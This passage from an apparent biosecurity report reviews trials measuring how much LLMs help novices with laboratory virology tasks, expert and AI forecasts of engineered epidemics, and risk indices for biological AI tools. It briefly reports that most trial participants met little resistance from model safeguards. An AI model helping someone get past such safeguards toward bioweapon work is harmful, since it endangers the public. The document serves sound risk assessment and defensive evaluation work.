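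The tasks and marking schemes changed between trials, so these figures don't form a trend. Anthropic's November 2026 exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 is even harder to compare, because its figures for work without the model were only graders' estimates.

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. They report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This number is an odds ratio, so it slightly overstates the gain in accuracy. Novices without LLMs were right about 5% of the time, which gives odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, so novices with LLMs were right about 18% of the time, roughly three and a half times as often.

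Few people took part. Ten people without a science background answered the multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without LLMs. This lets researchers compare each person with themselves, which removes differences in ability. But alternation isn't random assignment, and ten people are a small sample however many questions they answer. Another 47 people, who had a science or engineering background and could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each.

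Novices with LLMs beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with LLMs and 5% without, while experts scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time. The LLMs often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one molecular biology test, the LLMs scored 49% alone, while novices with access to them scored 25%. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate how much an inexperienced user will gain from it.

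LLMs gave no advantage on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. All participants had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that finding it would have been the hard part. An error in the instructions makes this result less reliable.

About 90% of participants with LLMs did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This doesn't fully support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that safeguards barely hinder misuse, because participants who didn't mention a refusal may still have received one, and all the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

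### A pilot in a real laboratory

None of these trials included hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with laboratory experience, to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, a common three-day procedure. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

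On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the AI group's favor about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the group without AI, but its description of who succeeded accounts for only two. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so the trial doesn't show what either group could have done without that help.

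The pilot was more useful for what the researchers observed. While designing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, but it kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. o1 seemed to avoid that mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal significance tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and samples will be too small. They prefer to record in detail where each person succeeds or fails.

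### The Active Site trial

The research nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, and did use formal tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. Active Site gave them all four hours of training in using LLMs, then randomly assigned 77 to the LLM group and 76 to the internet group.

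Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The LLM group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The internet group had the internet, but the researchers blocked LLMs. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and a set of goals, but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

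Three of the five tasks represented the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three as the main outcome. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
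| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The LLM group completed all three core tasks at 0.79 times the internet group's rate, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from LLMs cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to LLMs multiplying it by about two and a half. If two more people in the LLM group had completed all three tasks, the ratio would have been 1.18.

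The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture. The LLM group's success rate was 1.25 times as high, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), and its members succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 63% of the other group, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But leaving out people who missed sessions weakens the protection that random assignment gives against bias. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. If LLMs had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one significant result.

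Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so results from the other tasks inform the estimate for a task with few successes. It also allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that LLMs raise the success rate. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the outcome they had fixed in advance.

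The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of them, the LLM group had a higher completion rate than the control group. Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 out of 17. Both counts overstate the evidence, because people must complete the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones, so an early lead carries over. A model that uses only the furthest step each person reached gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people progress.

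Participants didn't find the LLMs especially helpful. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the LLM group's opinion of the models fell between weeks two and eight. Heavy LLM users did no better at cell culture than light users. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices don't know which follow-up questions to ask and can't tell when an answer is wrong, whereas benchmark questions are written by experts in precise technical language.

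The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would face. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But real attackers could work for longer than eight weeks and might be better at using LLMs.

### How large an effect the trial could detect

A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will give a significant result if an effect of a stated size is real. If people succeed at a rate $p_0$ without AI and $p_1$ with it, the number needed in each group is roughly

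$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

The two $z$ values depend on how strict the test is and how much power the researchers want. This trial tested only for an improvement, at a 5% significance level, so the values are 1.64 and 0.84 for 80% power. With about 76 people in each group and a base rate of 7%, the formula gives a $p_1$ of about 21%, so the trial could reliably detect only a tripling of the success rate. It would have missed a true doubling, from 7% to 14%, about six times out of ten. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take about 235 people per group, and detecting an increase of 1.42 times would take about 1,100.

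Hong and colleagues had expected a difference to be much easier to detect. Based on pilot work, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, which would have given 90% power with 75 people per group. Their assumption for cell culture in the internet group was about right (53%, against an actual 55%). But they had expected 58.5% of that group to assemble the DNA correctly and 42% to produce the virus, and only 18% and 12% did. Using the observed base rate, they later calculated that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success with LLMs and 73% power to detect a tripling. This broadly agrees with the rough calculation above, in which the rise from 7% to 21% is an odds ratio of 3.5.

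The trial is more informative about absolute uplift than about relative uplift. The LLM group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, and a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about ten points lower to seven points higher. A doubling of the completion rate is still possible, but the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for is not plausible for these participants and models. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked specialists and superforecasters to predict the result, which surprised most of them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

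### Wrong advice and lack of manual skill

Some readers took the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge is the main barrier for novices. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. To investigate, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' LLM conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes the findings.

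The reanalysis concentrates on the DNA assembly task. Before starting the manual work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way to join them. People can solve this problem on a computer, so LLMs should have been useful. Of the 77 people in the LLM group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Their notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method, which left only 29 with an approach that could have worked.

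| Outcome for the 60 people who requested materials | Original count | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong pieces or method | 4 | 31 |
| Had a workable approach but failed in the laboratory | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The original count suggested that nearly everyone had a good plan and that about four in five then failed at the lab work. The recount attributed more failures to bad plans than to lab work. The models often gave wrong advice, so lack of skill can't explain all the failures, but it explains some of them, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

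If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual work was 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues treat this as an upper estimate because nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with a correct plan. People who choose the right materials are probably more careful or better informed than average, which would also help them at the bench. The rate for all 60 would be 20% if none of the 31 would have succeeded with a correct plan, and 25% if one in ten would have.

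The recount also covers only the LLM group, so it can explain why LLM users failed, but not how much better than the internet group they would have done with correct advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so a new trial might find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but novices using the newer models would still have to do the manual work. The reanalysis also supports Romero-Severson and colleagues' argument for detailed records, because the notebooks helped to explain why the significance tests showed no clear effect on DNA assembly.

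In another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that vary widely in how hard they are to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably or to recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience offers little protection.

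Some of their evidence is weak. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees that US universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual synthetic biology competition. These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but students usually have teachers, and a lone attacker would not. The Active Site trial is better evidence because nobody taught its participants, and it partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet group grew human cells within eight weeks, which experts often say depends on tacit knowledge, but only 12% produced the virus. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still considered limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill significant barriers for non-experts.

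The practical disagreement is over how much of the harder kind of knowledge an attacker would need, and whether AI can supply it. The trial can't settle either question, because its tasks were easier than the work it was meant to represent and it tested only models that often got even the computer-based part wrong.

### A threshold for material uplift

Most of these trials tested whether AI had any effect. The results can mislead, because a trivial improvement can be statistically significant in a trial with thousands of participants, and a large one may not be in a trial with ten. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, proposed stating in advance how large an effect must be to matter.

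They call uplift "material" if it is statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures and is at least 10% of the range of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average has to rise by at least one point. The effect also has to appear in two separate comparisons. One is between people who write a plan with the model and people who write one without it. The other is between plans that people wrote without the model and the same plans after they revised them with its help.

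They applied these rules to an unreleased model, using plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks written by 527 participants with a little relevant training. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and a further test found that it no longer crossed the threshold. The biological plans showed no material uplift, although specialists rated 19% of those written with the model as containing expert-level instruction. If Amazon had looked only at the quality of the model's instructions, it would have flagged all four kinds of weapon.

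Fixing the rule in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away an unwelcome result, but the rule can miss large relative increases in small probabilities. Some of the scales record a plan's likelihood of success from 0% to 100%, so material uplift on them requires a rise of ten percentage points. A ninefold increase from 1% to 9% would not count. The biological plans written with the model received an average rating of 2.6% for the likelihood of mass casualties, so they could not have shown material uplift on that measure even if the model had raised the likelihood from almost zero.

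Falling short of the threshold also doesn't prove that the true effect is below it. If a model's true effect is exactly at the 10% line, the observed effect will fall below the line by chance in about half of trials, and the rule requires a pass in both comparisons. Under a stricter rule, a model would count as safe only if the whole plausible range of effects lay below the threshold. A small trial with an uncertain result would then be inconclusive instead of reassuring.

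### Cost, timing and design

Righetti, whose risk model appeared earlier, was one of two senior authors on the Active Site trial and described its lessons in a post for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million. He puts the cost of one well-known biology benchmark at $2.9 million and estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. He thinks people who can organise such work are scarcer than money, since this trial took a team of four more than a year.

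A trial large enough to detect a doubling would probably cost less than the nearly $6 million implied by a rate of about $12,000 per participant, because most of the expense is fixed. For the same reason, Righetti says, letting participants use an additional AI model costs little.

Timing is a bigger problem. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Righetti therefore suggests running trials about every six months to check whether benchmarks are still a good guide, while companies keep using benchmarks for each release. He limits the proposal to models whose safeguards a company can strengthen after release, which excludes downloadable models. He also wants companies to develop safeguards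 before a trial shows they are needed, because good safeguards can take months to build.

The Active Site trial studied novices, and Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be considerably harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the task is original research, and dual-use work at that level needs closer oversight. He wants researchers to start piloting such trials now. Active Site says it intends to repeat its own trial as models improve, and thinks the method could be extended to PhD students and to biological design tools.

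## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

Trials and benchmarks cover only some of the steps between a person who intends harm and an epidemic. For the other steps and the overall probability, analysts have to rely on people's judgment, usually that of specialists in biology or biosecurity, superforecasters, or both.

### Collecting and combining judgements

A forecasting question has to state what causes the event, how many people die and by when. If a survey asks only about "a serious biological attack", two people can give the same number while imagining different events. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), a study of public health forecasting, warns that experts are prone to overconfidence and anchoring, which means staying too close to a number they have already seen. Having people answer alone first, as in the IDEA protocol, guards against anchoring.

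Organisers then have to combine the answers. Most studies report the median, which one or two extreme answers can barely change. In an invented example, five experts give annual probabilities of 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%. The ordinary mean is about 1.3%, mostly because of the highest answer, and the geometric mean, which averages the answers on a log scale, is about 0.1%, so the choice of formula changes the result more than tenfold. The ordinary mean is again the right one for calculating expected deaths, if each expert is equally likely to be right.

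### Why forecasts of rare events are hard to score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Scoring rules also reward forecasts that distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A common rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

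$$E\big[(p-o)^2\big] = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The forecaster can only control the last term, and it is smallest when $p = q$, so honesty is the best strategy.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes works well when there are many questions and a fair share of the events happen. But suppose one forecaster gives an epidemic a 0.3% chance each year and another gives it 1.5%. As with the historical record, years without an epidemic barely help to choose between them, and it would take nearly 250 such years to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by five to one.

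The scoring rule also affects how clearly forecasts of rare events can be told apart. If an epidemic happened, forecasts of 0.005% and 1% would get Brier scores of 0.9999 and 0.9801, which are almost the same although one forecast was 200 times the other. Their logarithmic scores, calculated as minus the natural log of the probability given to what happened, would differ clearly, at 9.9 and 4.6.

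One partial remedy is to score many forecasts of unlikely events together. After a laboratory worker in Siberia died of plague in 2026, the Sentinel forecasting team gave a 0.7% chance (range 0.1% to 2.0%) that plague would kill more than 1,000 people worldwide in the next 12 months (quoted in Alexander, 2026, *Top Forecasters On The Plague*). That forecast alone will reveal little about the team's skill. But if the team made 1,000 unrelated forecasts at 0.7%, about seven of the events should happen if the probabilities were accurate, and 20 would suggest that they were too low. Even a good record would mostly concern natural outbreaks and accidents, not secret plots.

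### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 14 people counted as experts on biological risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them online with others of the same type and could revise them.

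Williams reports the median answers in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The organisers worried about information hazards, the risks of spreading true information, so they asked about the most extreme outcomes only in separate surveys, without written reasons.

| Question | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
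| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected laboratory escapes killing at least 1,000 people, by 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Expected bioweapon attacks killing at least 1,000 people, by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Expected bioweapon attacks killing at least 100,000 people, by 2050 | 0.19 | 0 |

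The last two rows add the medians for state and non-state actors. Superforecasters expected 0.038 attacks by non-state actors that would kill at least 100,000 people. That averages about 0.14% a year over the 28 years to 2050.

The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They gave a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill tens of millions of people, yet their median forecast for bioweapon attacks killing even 100,000 was zero. The forecasts' different end dates explain some of the gap, and an engineered pathogen could also escape by accident rather than be used in an attack. Williams suggests that the participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the experts were considering routes they weren't asked about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own.

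During the tournament, superforecasters cut their estimate of the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens by a factor of about ten, while the experts slightly raised theirs, so discussion did not bring the groups closer to agreement. Participants disagreed about which past events to count when calculating base rates. Most teams counted only events that would have met the exact terms of the question, which gave a base rate of zero for most bioweapon questions. Some argued that biological weapons have little strategic value because nobody can aim them, and others replied that this might not deter a state without nuclear weapons or a group that wants to kill everyone.

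*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating such risks. The tournament does compare well with the alternatives, but its expert medians come from very few people. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey on catastrophe and extinction. The organisers also recruited partly among people who study existential risk, who may be more worried than other biologists.

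### The 2025 study of AI capabilities

Participants in the tournament gave overall probabilities, so their forecasts couldn't show how much of the risk they attributed to AI. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked directly about AI's contribution in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

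Each expert and superforecaster estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They answered again for 13 scenarios, in each of which tests run in the first quarter of 2026 showed that LLMs had reached a different capability. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if an LLM matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and several other capabilities led to similar increases. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

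The two numbers constrain what the experts could consistently believe about AI progress. If $E$ is the epidemic and $C$ is the capability, then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + \big(1 - P(C)\big)\,P(E \mid \text{not } C)$$

With $P(E)$ at 0.3% and $P(E \mid C)$ at 1.5%, $P(C)$ can be at most 20%, even if the risk without the capability were zero. The median respondent did think the capability unlikely so soon and didn't expect it until after 2030, but models had nearly reached it. SecureBio was preparing to test models on the VCT during the survey, and by April 2025 it had found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, adds that models had probably reached another of the capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about creating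 a biological threat.

Experts in the study said they would consider human-caused pandemics five times more likely if a model passed the test. TIME went further, concluding that such pandemics might be five times more likely than a year earlier. The fivefold rise also does not measure the effect of troubleshooting help alone. In early 2025, a pass by 2026 would have implied that AI in general was advancing much faster than expected, and the experts may have been reacting to that.

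The study also asked how safeguards would change the risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if frontier models had to stay closed, companies protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). This is expert opinion about the safeguards combined, and they are not all in place while capable models are available to download.

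Respondents' median risk estimate was higher in the scenario where a model did well on a test (1.5%) than in the one where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus (1.25%), although the second scenario is far more alarming. This inconsistency makes the exact figures harder to trust. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that respondents were expressing general concern about capable AI more than weighing each scenario separately.

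### Forecasting the Active Site trial

In the institute's next survey, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group in the Active Site trial would complete all three core tasks. The trial's results were not yet in.

| | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
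| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents' median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters predicted the actual success rates most accurately, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. None of the between-group differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, though the order was the same in more than 75% of random resamples.

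Which group forecast better also depends on the measure. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they predicted a smaller relative effect from LLMs than the superforecasters did, which was closer to the result. The superforecasters' advantage came from better estimating how often novices fail. The median forecast of 12% for the internet group wasn't clearly wrong. Five of the 76 people in that group succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 15% for the underlying rate. The forecast of 27% for the LLM group is well outside the 95% interval for that group.

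The same people estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. This 200-fold gap between the quartiles shows the disagreement better than the confidence intervals around the medians in the 2025 study, which measure only how precisely the survey estimated the medians.

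Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers became much narrower. Respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so copying or anchoring may explain some of the narrowing.

Parry and colleagues also asked people to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of the LLM group succeeded but only 5% of the internet group did. This fivefold uplift raised the median outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%, slightly more than double. A smaller rise in risk than in skill makes sense if much of the risk doesn't come from novices. Let $s$ be the part of the risk that novices' skill doesn't affect, and $n$ the part that comes from novices when 5% of them succeed:

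$$s + n = 0.3\%, \qquad s + 5n = 0.7\%$$

This gives $n = 0.1\%$ and $s = 0.2\%$. At a 50% success rate, the formula predicts a risk of 1.2%, close to the respondents' median of 1.3%. So they answered as if two-thirds of the present risk came from other sources. Those could include states, trained attackers and accidents, since the question covered accidental as well as deliberate releases.

### Why the forecast stayed near 0.3%

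The two surveys are hard to reconcile. In early 2025, experts put the risk for 2028 at 1.5% if a model matched the top virology team. A model soon did, but when the institute asked about 2028 again, the median was 0.3%, with no sign of the expected increase. The trial's disappointing result can't explain this, because none of the respondents knew it yet.

The later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people. This should have made its forecasts higher, so the change in definition does not explain the difference between the two sets of forecasts.

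The institute also surveyed a different mix of people the second time. Some groups are more worried than others, so this may account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it. At least three-quarters of the later respondents gave 1% or less, so the gap doesn't depend on a few people near the middle. The two groups also agreed closely on similar questions. Both put the baseline risk at 0.3%. The first group put the risk at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza, and the second put it at 1.3% if half of the participants in a trial succeeded.

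Safeguards are a better candidate. AI companies strengthened theirs during 2025, and the experts had said that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. However, their estimate assumed closed frontier models, compulsory DNA screening and protection against jailbreaks, and stronger safeguards at a few companies don't meet all of those conditions.

The most likely explanation is that the experts overestimated what the test result would mean. They rated a high VCT score about as serious as half of all non-experts being able to make a virus. By late 2025 a model had reached that score and there was no sign that large numbers of novices had become capable, so it was reasonable to take the score less seriously. Some respondents may also not have known that a model had reached it. The trial later supported giving the score less weight, since models of about that generation didn't increase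 the share of novices who finished.

But the later respondents weren't consistent either. Before the results came in, their median forecast was that 27% of the LLM group would succeed, and their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3%. When asked to assume a 25% success rate with LLMs in a future trial, they gave a median risk of 0.7%. The comparison is imperfect because the imagined trial had a lower success rate without LLMs and took place a year later. Still, people seem to react more strongly to a result they are told to assume than to a similar one they already expect.

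None of this proves that 0.3% is the better number, since people may have been right about the 1.5% and then failed to act on it. Asking the original 46 experts again would remove the differences between samples, and in 2025 the institute told TIME that it planned to do so. Until someone does, a company shouldn't multiply its risk estimate by five because a model has passed a test.

### What accuracy on a trial is worth

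The superforecasters' success in predicting the trial's results is a reason to give more weight to their estimates of what novices can do in a laboratory, which is one input to a risk model. It is much weaker evidence that they can forecast epidemics. Parry and colleagues ranked all participants by accuracy on 12 questions with known answers, using a score that rewards narrow ranges that prove right. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards, somewhat below the median for the whole sample.

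If skill at predicting the trial carried over to epidemics, the most accurate forecasters should agree more about epidemics. They did to some extent, but the middle half of their first forecasts still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. Forecasts about a single trial also tend to be right or wrong together, so someone pessimistic about beginners would do well on many of the questions without knowing anything about terrorists' intentions or how epidemics spread.

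Forecasters in the two studies erred in opposite directions. In the first, models matched the best virologists on a test years earlier than forecasters expected, and in the second, models helped novices far less than expected. These errors could partly cancel out in an estimate of AI risk, so a plausible final figure doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

The trial result is also losing relevance as models improve. After seeing it, the median respondent expected 7% of an LLM group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, just above the 5.2% that respondents had been shown. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better advice, which is a reason to doubt both these forecasts and the fall in estimated risk to 0.2%.

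### Forecasts by AI models

Surveys take months, and experts tire of answering dozens of similar questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard that collects forecasts from AI models instead. Each week, four leading models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities for several kinds of catastrophe, including human-caused epidemics. The dashboard shows the median forecast. An epidemic can count if it kills 100,000 people or does $220 billion of damage. The survey of 77 people used a much higher financial threshold, $1 trillion, so the two sets of forecasts aren't directly comparable.

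The case for forecasting with AI models is that one matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting accuracy, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). But a model's record on ordinary questions, like a person's, is limited evidence of how well it forecasts rare catastrophes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls checking such estimates against real outcomes an unresolved problem. Some participants were wary of replacing experts with LLMs, though there was strong interest in testing whether it works. Human experts also disagree so much that they are an uncertain standard of comparison, according to the report.

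So far, the AI models have given higher probabilities than the experts for AI catastrophe in general, a broader subject than biology. In September 2026, the models' median probability that AI would cause an event killing at least 10% of humanity by 2050 was 6%, with individual models ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. A few months earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel gave 2% on a similar question. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI develops slowly and 5% if it develops rapidly.

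AIRO also asks each model how its forecast would change if AI advanced faster than predicted. In September the models forecast the best score on an index of AI capability in March 2027. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42. If the best score does reach that level, anyone can check whether the catastrophe forecasts rise as predicted. Newer models may have replaced these four on the dashboard by then, so the check will be most reliable if the institute also asks the same four again.

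## Scoring schemes for biological AI tools and research projects

A laboratory trial or an expert survey takes months and covers a few AI systems at most, but reviewers of biological AI tools have more than a thousand to assess, many of them from academic laboratories. Active Site spent $1.9 million on its trial. At that price, running one trial for each of the 1,131 tools in a recent survey would cost more than $2 billion.

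Reviewers also have very little data on each tool. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures. Any estimate of the probability that one of these tools will be misused would be mostly guesswork. But reviewers still have to decide whether to test a tool further, ask its developers to restrict it or leave it alone, and committees that oversee research projects face similar decisions. They therefore rate every tool or project on the same few criteria, combine the ratings into a score and start with the highest-scoring ones.

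### The Global Risk Index

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in September 2025. Zakaria (2026) describes its method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogen properties. They then found 1,131 tools from 76 countries (Chan and colleagues count 1,107) and picked 57 of the most advanced for detailed assessment.

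The team rated these 57 tools on misuse-relevant capability (what the tool could contribute to an attack) and on maturity and availability (how well developed the tool is and how easily someone could get it). They combined the ratings into a composite score and used it to sort the tools into three bands. Zakaria doesn't give the formula, though the choice of formula can change which tools rank highest.

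RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several red tools had functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

The team chose the 57 scored tools because they were advanced, so these proportions, including the 23% rated red, can't be extended to the other thousand or so unscored tools.

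The most quoted result is that 61.5% of the red tools (eight of 13) are fully open source, so anyone can download and change them. Reclassifying one tool would move that figure by about eight percentage points. The scoring itself may also explain part of the pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, attributes the high ratings to both dangerous capabilities and accessibility. If accessibility raises a tool's score, open-source tools will be overrepresented in the red band even if they are no more capable than the rest.

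Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between misuse-relevant capability and accessibility. Developers evidently don't restrict the more dangerous tools more tightly. Some do restrict access, such as Google DeepMind, which offers its protein design tool AlphaProteo only to selected researchers. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another study in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

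The index does not name the 57 tools. In the hackathon paper *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) assume that the team left out the names to avoid helping attackers, which seems likely. Without the names, outsiders cannot easily check the ratings. To study protein engineering, the category with the most tools that needed action, Manlangit and colleagues had to assemble a substitute list from public databases. They acknowledge that the list lacks some influential tools. An index can also miss tools, since its compilers can score only those that their search finds.

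### The Risk Index Observatory

A list of tools goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared within the 18 months before the research, and developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. RAND is therefore building the Risk Index Observatory, which it plans to update continuously. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will also get the detailed assessments.

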